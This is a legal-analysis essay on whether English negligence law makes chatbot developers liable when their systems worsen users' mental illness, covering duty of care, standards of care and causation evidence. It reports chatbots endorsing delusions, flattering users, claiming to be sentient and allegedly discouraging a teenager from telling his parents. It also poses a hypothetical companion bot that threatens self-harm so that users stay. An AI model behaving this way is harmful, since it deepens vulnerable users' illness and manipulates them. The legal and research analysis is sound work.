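The argument that a developer created the danger is strongest when its chatbot's replies fed a delusion, because the company's software agreed with something false that the user typed. The developer will answer that no employee wrote the reply or could have predicted it, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) gives that defence limited weight. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

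The panel is more lenient about misuse. It compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misusing an AI model could do far more damage than misusing a knife. In any case, a man who sincerely tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded signals is not misusing it in the way a criminal misuses a knife.

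Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how generally the court describes it. Abungu (2026), writing about AI agents, expects plaintiffs to describe the risk generally and defendants to focus on the particular outcome. English law tends to favour the general description. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish appeal that English courts follow, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole and the explosion burned him badly. No one could have foreseen an explosion, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from the lamp were foreseeable. Similarly, a user should only have to show that the developer could have foreseen mental illness, whatever the delusion was about.

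Whether the harm was foreseeable also depends on when it occurred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company wrote that May that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI could hardly call the risk unforeseeable after that, though someone who fell ill in 2023 would have a harder case.

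A chatbot's replies respond to what one person has just disclosed, whereas a newspaper columnist writes the same words for every reader. In its closeness, the relationship between developer and user therefore resembles employment more than publishing. The developer will say that it has hundreds of millions of users and knows none of them, and A&O Shearman notes that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class. But the manufacturer in *Donoghue* did not know its customers either, and account holders are a fairly definite group, although that group normally excludes a bereaved parent.

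Fairness is the least settled of the four premises. The argument for a duty is that the company decides how the chatbot behaves and can test thousands of conversations, while each user sees only their own. The main objection is that companies afraid of liability would overreact, for example by ending every conversation in which someone mentions feeling sad. That would hurt lonely people who find a chatbot helpful late at night. This risk is a better reason for judges to limit how much care they demand than to demand none. Requiring a diagnosable illness would also exclude most small claims.

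American courts start from a broader idea of duty. The blog AI Laws describes a ruling in which the court asked whether the developer had created a foreseeable "zone of risk" and could control that risk. Florida courts use this test, and in May 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's case let her negligence claim proceed. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that American courts still need to expand the duty of care to cover some emotional injuries, but only in cases where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

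An English court would probably accept that a developer owes users a duty to take reasonable care that its chatbot's replies do not make them mentally ill, but it is much less likely to accept a general duty to look after them.

### Harmful replies and missing help

English law treats harming someone differently from failing to help them. A passer-by who watches a stranger drown is not liable, even if a rescue would have been easy.

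The UK Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). A driver skidded on black ice, called the police and began warning other motorists. Officers put up a warning sign, cleared the debris and left with the sign, although the ice was still there. About twenty minutes later another car skidded, and two men died. The widow of one sued the police. The court held that the police had owed her husband no duty, because the road was no more dangerous than if they had never come.

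Whether a chatbot harmed a user or only failed to help depends on how the user would have fared without the conversations. If an adult who developed delusions would otherwise have stayed well, the chatbot made them worse off, and the claim is that the developer caused harm. By contrast, a teenager who mentions a suicide plan once and receives a bland reply with no helpline number would not have received the number without the chatbot either. In that case the developer has failed to help, and it is ordinarily not liable for that.

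A chatbot conversation can involve both causing harm and failing to prevent it. A driver who forgets to brake has failed to act, but judges treat the crash as harm the driver caused because the driving created the danger. Similarly, if months of conversation deepened a teenager's despair, the chatbot's failure to refer the teenager for help is part of a harmful activity that the developer conducted carelessly. The family's lawyers should therefore base the claim on the conversations as a whole.

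The judges in *Tindall* also recognised an exception that could help families. Someone who stops another person from helping can be liable if they knew or should have known that the other person would have helped. The widow could not use this exception because she had not alleged that the officers should have known about the first driver's warnings.

*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) summarises the Raine family's allegations that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, informed him about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT advised him over a hundred times to consult crisis resources. Those messages are relevant to whether the company took reasonable care, but they do not rebut the allegation that other messages dissuaded him from telling his parents.

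California's highest court has also distinguished therapists from other counsellors. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him, partly for not referring him to a psychiatrist. The court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to make such a referral. In the *Tarasoff* case, as recounted by the research institute LawAI, the same court required therapists to take reasonable care to protect identifiable people from a dangerous patient. OpenAI's lawyers are likely to compare ChatGPT to the pastors, though the comparison would be less convincing for a chatbot that its developer presents as a therapist.

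### Marketing, crisis features and monitoring

Someone who takes responsibility for another person's safety has to exercise reasonable care, even if they were free to refuse. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance service repeatedly said an ambulance was on its way to a woman having an asthma attack. The ambulance took about 40 minutes, and she stopped breathing. The court held the service liable, partly because her husband would have driven her to hospital if he had known about the delay. The same reasoning could apply to an app that tells a frightened user it has alerted someone when it has not.

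In *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), a compulsive gambler asked a bookmaker to bar him from telephone betting for six months. Staff agreed but did not do it, and he lost about £2 million. The trial judge held that the bookmaker had no general duty to protect problem gamblers from themselves, but that it had taken on responsibility for this promise. The claim still failed because the gambler would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers, and the Court of Appeal agreed. By analogy, a developer that promises to direct people in crisis to a helpline has to run that feature carefully, but does not become responsible for their mental health in general.

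Monitoring users is, on its own, weaker evidence that a developer has assumed responsibility for them. In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), the council had investigated and monitored two children whose neighbours were harassing the family. The UK Supreme Court held that the council had not assumed responsibility for the children, because monitoring was not a service the family could be expected to rely on. Similarly, users cannot rely on a developer's crisis-detection software if they have never heard of it.

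The UKJT suggests that an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has actively issued updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman recognises that this could disadvantage more careful companies, but responds that withholding a safety update makes an injury more likely and will make the company look careless if a court finds that it owed a duty anyway.

Wong argues in *Chatbots duty of care* that a provider's duty depends largely on what it tells users about the chatbot. A provider that advertises an "intelligent assistant", for example, might have to offer advice as reliable as a human secretary's. Wong is writing about false information, but the argument could extend to mental health, because a company that advertises emotional support encourages people to rely on the chatbot when they are unwell.

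Disclaimers offer developers limited protection, because under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 a business cannot exclude its liability to consumers for personal injury caused by negligence, which includes impairment of mental condition. A clear notice could still help a developer show that users had no reason to treat the chatbot as a therapist. Paying subscribers may not have to establish a duty of care in negligence, because the Act implies a promise of reasonable care and skill into consumer contracts for services. But it is unsettled whether a chatbot subscription is a contract for a service or for digital content, which has its own rules.

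A patient given a chatbot as part of NHS treatment would be in a stronger position. The UKJT says that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps, because it cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. The same argument should apply to a chatbot the trust uses for therapy.

### The UKJT and the Ada Lovelace Institute

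In December 2025, the think tank Ada Lovelace Institute and the law firm AWO published a more pessimistic analysis. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes them as saying that English law provides "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants.

*UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) presents four scenarios, including one about a mental wellbeing assistant that seems emotionally attuned but misses signs that a user is getting worse and never directs them to professional help. The resulting harms include psychological harm from the missed chance to intervene, emotional dependency and social withdrawal.

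A claimant would struggle on these facts under any reading of English law. The assistant fails to help, which is usually not enough for liability, and the law does not compensate dependency or withdrawal without an illness. The outcome might be different if the assistant had endorsed a delusion or if its developer had promised to detect a crisis.

Smakman's practical objections apply more widely. Data protection rights entitle users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an explanation of how the assistant behaved in their case. A wellbeing app is unlikely to count as a medical device, which would be subject to stricter rules. People who trust an assistant may not notice that it is harming them.

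The UKJT was answering a narrower question, whether judges can apply existing principles to AI. Both groups can be right, because a claim can be sound in law and still be too expensive to bring or too hard to prove. They differ more on what should happen next. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the panel's conclusion that English law can largely manage without a special liability regime for AI, while Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* quotes the institute's call for "urgent policymaker and regulator action". Even the UKJT expects some "liability gaps" over proving causation, according to the Law Gazette.

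The UKJT offers little specific guidance on mental illness. According to Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI* (2026), its January 2026 draft divided harm into economic, physical and reputational, and treated personal injury as physical. English lawyers usually count psychiatric illness as personal injury, so the discussion of physical harm should apply in principle. But its examples include a missed diagnosis and a factory robot that fails to recognise a wheelchair user. Neither A&O Shearman's nor Mandagere's summary of the final Statement mentions psychiatric illness or the special rules from *Alcock*. The Statement therefore supports a duty towards users in general more strongly than one that covers purely mental harm.

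### Intentional harm by words

A separate tort covers people who deliberately cause harm by what they say. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a man told a publican's wife, as a joke, that her husband had broken both legs in an accident. The shock made her ill for weeks, and she won damages.

The UK Supreme Court restated the rule in *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), when it allowed the pianist James Rhodes to publish a memoir about his childhood sexual abuse. His former wife had tried to stop the book, fearing it would harm their son. Under *Rhodes*, a defendant is liable only if they directed words or conduct at the claimant without justification or reasonable excuse, and intended to cause physical harm or severe mental or emotional distress. Recklessness is not enough. The claimant must also have suffered physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness. Judges can infer intention from the evidence,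 but can no longer presume it just because the harm was likely.

A claim that depends on intent to cause severe distress rarely fits a developer. A company may want users to keep talking, or even to become dependent, as the Californian plaintiffs allege, without intending such distress. A model's "intention" does not count because software is not a legal person.

The closest case would be a companion chatbot designed to distress users into staying by begging and threatening self-harm whenever they tried to cancel. If judges followed the UKJT's reasoning about deceit, which is based on whether there was sufficient human involvement in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment, the developer could be liable even if no employee had read the particular message. The tort fits more easily if someone sets up a chatbot to torment a former partner, but the defendant would then be that person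 rather than the developer.

### What a reasonable developer would do

A developer that owes a duty must take the care that a reasonable developer would take in its position. Judges weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the cost and drawbacks of preventing it. A terrible reply does not by itself prove carelessness. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which describes the UKJT's draft, lists data quality, development and testing processes, and the design of guardrails among what a court would examine.

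For the adult with delusions, the court would want to know whether the company had tested the chatbot in conversations lasting weeks, and whether any test user had held a false belief. In the UKJT's robot example, a company that skips real-world testing would probably be negligent if the robot injured a wheelchair user. Testing a chatbot only on short, cheerful conversations looks like a similar mistake.

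A negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system went wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes that American courts address this problem by adapting the malfunction doctrine from product liability for use in negligence cases. Under that doctrine, a jury can infer a defect from the way a product failed.

Industry practice is useful evidence of what care is reasonable, but an entire industry can be careless. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), shipyard workers had lost their hearing over decades in which employers generally ignored noise. The judge held the employers liable only from 1963, when the government published guidance and suitable ear protection was on sale. Before then, the whole industry had accepted the problem and little protection was available. For chatbots, a court would similarly ask when developers learned about the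 risks of sycophancy and had workable ways to measure and reduce it.

Courts have few official standards to help them decide what care a developer should reasonably take. Smakman describes the standard of care for AI assistants as poorly defined, and researchers quoted in Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* say that AI characters still lack clear standards, even where new laws regulate them as products. This makes the outcome of a case harder to predict, but judges decided what was reasonable long before technical standards existed, usually with the help of experts.

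Clinical guidance would be relevant, though a court is unlikely to expect a general-purpose chatbot to meet a psychiatrist's standard. In *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an abscess after a jeweller pierced her ears, and the judge held him to the standard of a careful jeweller, not a surgeon. A developer that advertises its chatbot as a therapist would face a higher standard. Guidance can also help the defence. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS, tells clinicians not to use scoring tools to predict suicide, so a developer could argue that it should not have to predict suicide from a few ambiguous remarks, although this would not excuse ignoring a user who describes a plan.

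The company's internal documents may be the most damaging evidence. The judge in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) said that an employer with more than average knowledge of a risk may have to take more than average precautions. In its account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI admits that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour slightly off, and that it released the update anyway because other tests and user feedback looked good. A claimant would say that OpenAI ignored a warning. The company could reply that the warning was vague and that it reversed the update within days. A written prediction that the model would reinforce delusions would be much harder to explain.

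### Users who are already vulnerable

Knowing that a particular person is vulnerable raises the standard of care. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), a garage worker who was blind in one eye lost his sight when a chip of metal hit the other. Employers did not usually give goggles to workers doing his job, but the House of Lords held that his employer should have done so because it knew about his blind eye. Similarly, if a user tells a chatbot that they have bipolar disorder and have stopped taking their medicine, a reasonable developer would want its system to respond more cautiously from then on. The same applies if the developer knows that the user is 15.

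Developers also have to allow for vulnerable people they cannot identify. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workmen had protected a trench in a pavement well enough for people who could see, but a blind man tripped over the barrier and lost his hearing. About one person in 500 was blind, and the House of Lords held that this was common enough that the board should have planned for blind pedestrians, particularly as a light fence would have been sufficient. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about one in 670, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both proportions are lower than the one in *Haley*, but the possible harm includes death.

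A company whose software flagged a conversation as a crisis, or stored a note about the user's diagnosis, would struggle to claim that it didn't know the user was at risk. A developer that chose not to scan for danger to avoid having this knowledge would still risk liability, because judges also ask what the company ought to have known. Its competitors' use of scanning tools is evidence that it could have found out.

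## Proving that the chatbot caused the illness

A claimant who has shown that the developer was careless must still prove that the carelessness caused the illness. This depends on whether talking to a chatbot can cause or worsen mental illness at all, and whether it did so for this claimant. American lawyers call these questions general and specific causation. English judges separate them less formally, but a claimant can lose on either.

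In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a man with Parkinson's disease had worked with an industrial solvent. According to the law publisher ICLR, the trial judge held the company liable for all the consequences of his disease, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. *Material Contribution, in fact… where do we stand?*, by the Scottish advocates Murray and Crawford, explains that the evidence showed only that the solvent was a risk factor for Parkinson's. A risk factor is more common among people with a disease, but it may not have contributed to a particular person's illness.

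### Whether chatbots can make people ill

The most detailed evidence comes from individual patients. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs contain replies that encouraged the belief. But she was also taking prescription stimulants and had gone without sleep, and both can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medicine. Three months later she relapsed, after stopping that medicine, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots intensively. With so many factors present at once, doctors cannot tell which of them mattered.

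*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. The researchers classed 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking, and found that the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. The logs show what a harmful conversation can look like, but not how often similar conversations leave people unharmed, because the researchers looked for people who reported harm.

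Health records cover more patients in less detail. In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening delusions. They also found patients who had used chatbots helpfully, for example for companionship. The true number harmed could be much higher, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. It could also be lower, because a record that a patient discussed a delusion with ChatGPT does not show that ChatGPT made it worse.

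Survey results may also reflect reverse causation, in which the illness leads to the chatbot use. Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. The survey measured AI use and symptoms at the same time, so people may have turned to AI because they were depressed. The same could happen with psychosis. Someone entering a manic episode may turn to a chatbot in the middle of the night because they are sleeping little and want to talk, and someone who has become suspicious of their friends may prefer to confide in a chatbot.

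Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Neither the version nor the kind of conversation made a consistent difference to loneliness or dependence. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent at the end, but the amount of use was not assigned, so reverse causation is possible here too. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and it was far too small to detect an illness that affects a few people in every 100,000.

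A trial has also found evidence of benefit. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave a therapy chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put the others on a waiting list. Among users with depression, depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, more than among those on the waiting list. However, specialists had built Therabot for treatment, and staff monitored its messages. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary chatbot, GPT-4o, with 2,302 British adults. Those who discussed personal problems often followed its advice but were no better off in the long run than those who had talked about hobbies.

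Two experiments on healthy people make it plausible that talking to a chatbot could affect delusions. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with people who believed conspiracy theories, and their belief fell by about a fifth and stayed lower for at least two months. So a chatbot can strengthen or weaken a firmly held belief, depending on how it replies. But a delusion is harder to change than belief in a conspiracy theory, and neither experiment measured illness.

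Researchers have also tested how models reply to people in trouble. Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) ran eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user became increasingly deluded. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested help or tried to make the user safer. McBain and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude did not directly answer the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. These tests used older models, which makes them more useful in the current lawsuits, which concern harm from a similar period. The tests are better evidence of carelessness than of causation because they involved no real users who could fall ill.

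Epidemiologists often use a list of considerations that Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965 to decide whether a link is causal. Murray and Crawford suggest that lawyers ask similar questions, including whether the exposure and illness were close in time, whether there is a plausible mechanism and whether more exposure means more illness. For chatbots, the mechanism is plausible and the timing fits in some cases, but the evidence linking heavier use to more illness comes from studies that cannot rule out that illness leads to heavier use. A judge could reasonably accept that a chatbot can worsen a delusion in someone who is already becoming ill, but it is less certain that a chatbot can make a previously healthy person psychotic. This uncertainty is less of a problem for claimants because English law also compensates the worsening of an illness.

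### OpenAI's count of users in crisis

OpenAI's October 2025 figures are often cited as a measure of the harm. They imply that, of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, about 560,000 a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates could change considerably.

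These figures count troubled users, many of whom would have been troubled anyway. A suicide helpline has a much higher proportion of suicidal callers, but that isn't evidence that the helpline made them suicidal. To show that ChatGPT caused users' illnesses, researchers would need to know whether each person's symptoms began before the conversations, and how many similar people fell ill without using ChatGPT.

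Psychosis is also common enough that many cases would coincide with chatbot use by chance. A 2019 review by Jongsma and colleagues put the rate of new psychotic disorders at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. If that rate applied to 800 million ChatGPT users, over 200,000 of them would develop psychosis each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have told it about their new beliefs in the preceding weeks.

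### The "but for" test

The starting point for an individual claimant is the "but for" test. The claimant must show a likelihood above 50% that they would not have become ill without the defendant's carelessness. According to Burges Salmon, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) sees no particular difficulty in applying this test to AI in general, but accepts that opaque and autonomous systems can make it harder to satisfy.

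The court compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had been careful, rather than if there had been no chatbots. For the adult with delusions, a judge would have to decide what a more careful version of the chatbot would have replied when he first mentioned the coded signals, and whether reading that reply would have kept him well. The claim fails if he would have ignored the reply or tried other companies' chatbots until one agreed with him. The gambler's claim in *Calvert* failed for much the same reason.

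Experiments can help show whether a safeguard would have changed the chatbot's replies. A&O Shearman reports the UKJT's suggestion that experts run simulations with different inputs or guardrails. An expert could feed the claimant's actual messages into the original model, with and without an extra safeguard, and count how often each version endorses the delusion. Each version would need many runs because the replies are partly random. The expert would also have to simulate the claimant's messages once the replies began to differ, since he would no longer have written the same ones. Even with a perfect simulation of the chatbot, psychiatrists would still have to judge how the claimant would have responded to different replies.

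A claim can fail completely if the harm occurred before the defendant did anything wrong. In the UK Supreme Court's *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024), Japanese knotweed had spread from a council's land to Mr Davies's before 2004, but the council did nothing legally wrong until 2013. He recovered nothing for the fall in his property's value, because the knotweed had caused it before then. If a user's delusion was fully formed before the developer released a carelessly designed version of its model, the developer could make the same argument. The user would then have to prove that the illness became worse or lasted longer because of that version.

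A developer is less likely to succeed by arguing that the chatbot's unpredictability breaks the chain of causation. Mandagere describes how the UKJT compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually relieve a careless adult of responsibility. Whether a user's own deliberate act breaks the chain is a separate question, which arises mainly after a suicide.

### Material contribution to the illness

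The "but for" test works badly when several causes act together. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed a lung disease after inhaling silica dust from pneumatic hammers and grinders. His employer could not have prevented the hammers' dust, but it had carelessly let the grinders' extraction system become blocked. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the grinders' dust had materially contributed to the disease, meaning that its contribution was more than negligible. The steelworker did not have to prove that he would have stayed healthy without that dust.

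*Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008) is closer to a chatbot case. A hospital's poor care and an illness that was nobody's fault both weakened a patient, and in that state she had a cardiac arrest. She won even though doctors could not say whether the illness alone would have caused it. A chatbot user might argue that a divorce, weeks of bad sleep and the chatbot's encouragement combined to cause a psychosis.

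That argument requires evidence that the chatbot did contribute, not just that it could have. In *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State for Health*, the High Court judge Davison (2026) dealt with 23 claims over the deaths of care home residents from Covid-19. The families blamed government policy and the homes for letting in infected people without isolating them, but conceded they could not prove that those people had infected their relatives. Davison rejected the Covid claims because raising the amount of virus in a building is not the same as infecting someone. A claimant would have the same problem if a psychiatrist told the court only that sycophantic chatbots increase the risk of psychosis.

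The user with delusions has a better chance than those families if he can show from the logs that the chatbot's replies became part of his illness. Suppose he believed that his neighbours were sending signals, the chatbot gave him a code for reading them, and he was soon staying up all night to decode them. A psychiatrist could then explain how the replies had made the delusion more elaborate and deprived him of sleep, whereas nobody can trace a virus particle in this way. The developer's psychiatrist would answer that delusions take their details from whatever is around the patient, as earlier patients' delusions did from radio and television, and that the illness would have been just as severe with other details.

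The UKJT added a discussion of material contribution to its final Statement, but its version is narrower. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. Mandagere reports that the principle applies only where there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have happened without their combined actions. That could help a user if two companies' chatbots both endorsed the user's delusion. It would not help if the other causes of the illness were a divorce and insomnia, because no one committed a wrong in causing them, and that user would do better to rely on *Bonnington* and *Bailey*.

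According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT says the UK Supreme Court has recently endorsed material contribution as a more general principle. Neither Mishcon de Reya nor Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) names the decision, but the description fits *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021). The judges in that case imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, yet it seems right to call each of them a cause. If the decision is *Arch*, it gives claimants only modest support, because it concerned insurance for businesses' pandemic losses, not liability for injury.

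Judges have recently discouraged claimants from using material contribution to rescue weak cases. LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025) describes an appeal about psychiatric care and a suicide, in which the Court of Appeal confirmed that the "but for" test comes first and that material contribution is not a substitute. A chatbot claimant should therefore argue "but for" causation first and material contribution as an alternative.

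### The *Fairchild* exception

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos. No one could prove scientifically whose asbestos was responsible, so under the ordinary rule every employer would have escaped liability. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk of the disease.

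The UKJT thinks the "black box" nature of AI might similarly lead a court to approach causation differently if it is scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened. In most chatbot cases, though, the parties can read what the chatbot wrote, and they disagree about whether the user would have fallen ill without it. Even complete knowledge of how the model works would not settle that disagreement.

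*Fairchild* also has strict conditions. The claimant must show that it is inherently impossible to prove how the injury happened, and that it resulted from the kind of risk the defendant created. Davison illustrates the first condition with counsel's example that even cameras recording a mesothelioma victim's entire working life would not help identify which fibres caused the disease. The Covid families' problem, by contrast, was "lack of evidence". The chatbot user's problem looks more like the Covid families', because a full record of the user's conversations and daily life would do much to help a psychiatrist identify the cause.

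The second condition is a greater obstacle. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby went blind after a hospital gave him too much oxygen. The oxygen could have caused the blindness, but so could four medical conditions common in premature babies. The House of Lords refused to presume that the oxygen was the cause. The same difficulty arises when a psychosis might have come from cannabis, heredity or a chatbot.

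The Court of Appeal applied *Fairchild* to lung cancer from asbestos in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), so Murray and Crawford go slightly too far when they say that it applies only to mesothelioma. Davison accepts that it could in theory apply more widely, but notes that attempts to extend it have almost always failed. A chatbot claimant might be able to rely on it if the evidence showed that chatbots had caused the illness and the only doubt was which of two careless developers was responsible. Even then, each developer would probably pay only in proportion to the risk it had created, because Parliament has imposed full liability only for mesothelioma.

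### Attributing an illness by arithmetic

If researchers eventually measure how often users fall ill, lawyers will be tempted to calculate the probability that a chatbot caused a particular illness. The calculation starts with the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of illness among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. The probability of causation is then:

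(RR − 1) / RR

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 in every 100,000 users of a carefully designed chatbot develop a delusional disorder in a year, compared with 15 in every 100,000 users of a careless version. The relative risk is 1.5. Of the 15 people who became ill, 10 would have become ill anyway and five would not, so the probability that the carelessness caused any one person's illness is 5/15, or 33%. If statistics are the only evidence, all 15 claims fail. If the careless version's rate is instead 25 in every 100,000, the relative risk is 2.5 and the probability is 15/25, or 60%. All 25 claimants then win, including the 10 who would have become ill anyway.

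| Cases per 100,000, careful version | Cases per 100,000, careless version | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 60% |

The relative risk therefore has to be above 2, since a probability of exactly 50% is not enough. In *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), women who had suffered blood clots sued the makers of newer contraceptive pills. The claims failed because the judge concluded that the newer pills probably carried about 1.7 times the risk of older ones. American courts have used the same threshold. In the *Daubert* litigation over the morning sickness drug Bendectin, a federal appeal court applying California law held in 1995 that the families had to show the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

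No study yet provides a usable figure for chatbots. The depression survey by Perlis and colleagues found that the odds of depression were about 1.3 times as high among people who used AI more. Even if AI use had caused the whole difference, the probability that it caused a particular user's depression would be at most 23%. The survey also compared people by how much AI they used, whereas a negligence claim requires comparing a carelessly developed chatbot with a carefully developed one.

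The UK Supreme Court examined the doubling-of-risk test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Mrs Costello had died of mesothelioma after light exposure to asbestos at work, which had increased her risk by 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general atmosphere. Her employer argued that her daughter could succeed only if the exposure had more than doubled the risk. The court rejected this argument because *Fairchild* applied, but several judges also discussed using statistics in other cases. Lord Rodger said that statistics do not describe the individual, so a court normally needs something more before deciding what happened to one person. Lord Kerr warned that epidemiological evidence could carry a "false air of authority". Lord Phillips was more willing to use relative risk to choose between two alternative causes, but saw no place for it where two causes had acted together.

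Lord Phillips's distinction makes the calculation less useful in chatbot cases, since insomnia, stress and a sycophantic chatbot are likely to act together. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have pointed out that the formula can also underestimate harm. Suppose a chatbot causes ten people to have breakdowns six months earlier than they otherwise would have, but within the same year. The annual rate stays the same and the formula gives zero, even though the chatbot has harmed all ten.

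Averages also hide differences between people. If the relative risk across all users is 1.5, the chatbot might have no effect on most of them and a very large effect on those who talk to it all night and have a family history of psychosis. A claimant in the second group would want figures for similar users, and would also use the chat logs and medical records to supply the "something more".

### Claimants who were already vulnerable

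A previous illness, or a family history of one, does not defeat a claim by itself. A defendant who is liable must pay for the full harm, even if a more robust person would have suffered less. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip and triggered a cancer he was already prone to. His employer was liable for his death, although it could have foreseen only a burn.

The rule also covers mental illness. In *Brice v Brown* (1984), a woman with a longstanding personality disorder was in a taxi accident with her daughter and became severely and bizarrely ill. She recovered damages because an ordinary person in her position could have suffered some psychiatric injury, even though the defendant could not have foreseen how severe hers would be. A chatbot user with a hidden tendency to psychosis could rely on this case, but only after proving that the developer failed to take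 reasonable care and should have foreseen some mental illness.

Vulnerability does affect the amount of damages. In *BAE Systems v Konczak* (2017), a secretary was already under strain from earlier events at work when her manager told her that women take things more emotionally than men. The remark triggered a mental illness, and an employment tribunal awarded her about £360,000 for sex discrimination. BAE argued that it should pay only part of this because the earlier events had contributed. The Court of Appeal said that judges should divide the damages if they can identify, even roughly, a part of the illness that the defendant did not cause. It upheld the full award because she had no mental illness before the remark that could be separated from the later one.

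A chatbot user whose existing depression worsened would therefore recover damages only for the worsening. The adult with delusions, who had no psychiatric history, could argue that his illness is a single harm and that the developer must pay for all of it, even if a divorce also contributed.

The court can make a separate reduction for the chance that the illness would have developed later anyway. Suppose a claimant's future loss of earnings is £200,000, and the judge finds a 30% chance that a similar breakdown would have ended his career even without the chatbot. The award for that loss might fall to £140,000. In schizophrenia cases, developers are likely to argue that a family history justifies a large reduction, but it would justify only a small one by itself, because most people with an affected parent or sibling never develop the illness.

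### What chat logs can prove

A dated record of much of what happened gives chatbot claimants an advantage over most people who sue over a mental illness. Chat logs can help date a false belief and show whether the user or the chatbot introduced it. They also show what the user disclosed about medicines or previous illness, and how the chatbot replied. The times of the messages may show that the user began sleeping much less, which helps a psychiatrist date the start of a manic episode.

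The logs are weaker evidence of what the user believed. A person who writes about secret signals may be deluded, joking or planning a novel. The logs also omit what happened elsewhere, such as drug use, losing a job or hours on a forum whose members shared the delusion. They cannot show what the user would have done after a different reply. The order of events is useful evidence but not conclusive, because an illness may begin before the first strange message. Excerpts can be particularly misleading, because both sides can find passages that suit them in thousands of pages. The court should see the whole record, including any crisis messages and what the user wrote after them.

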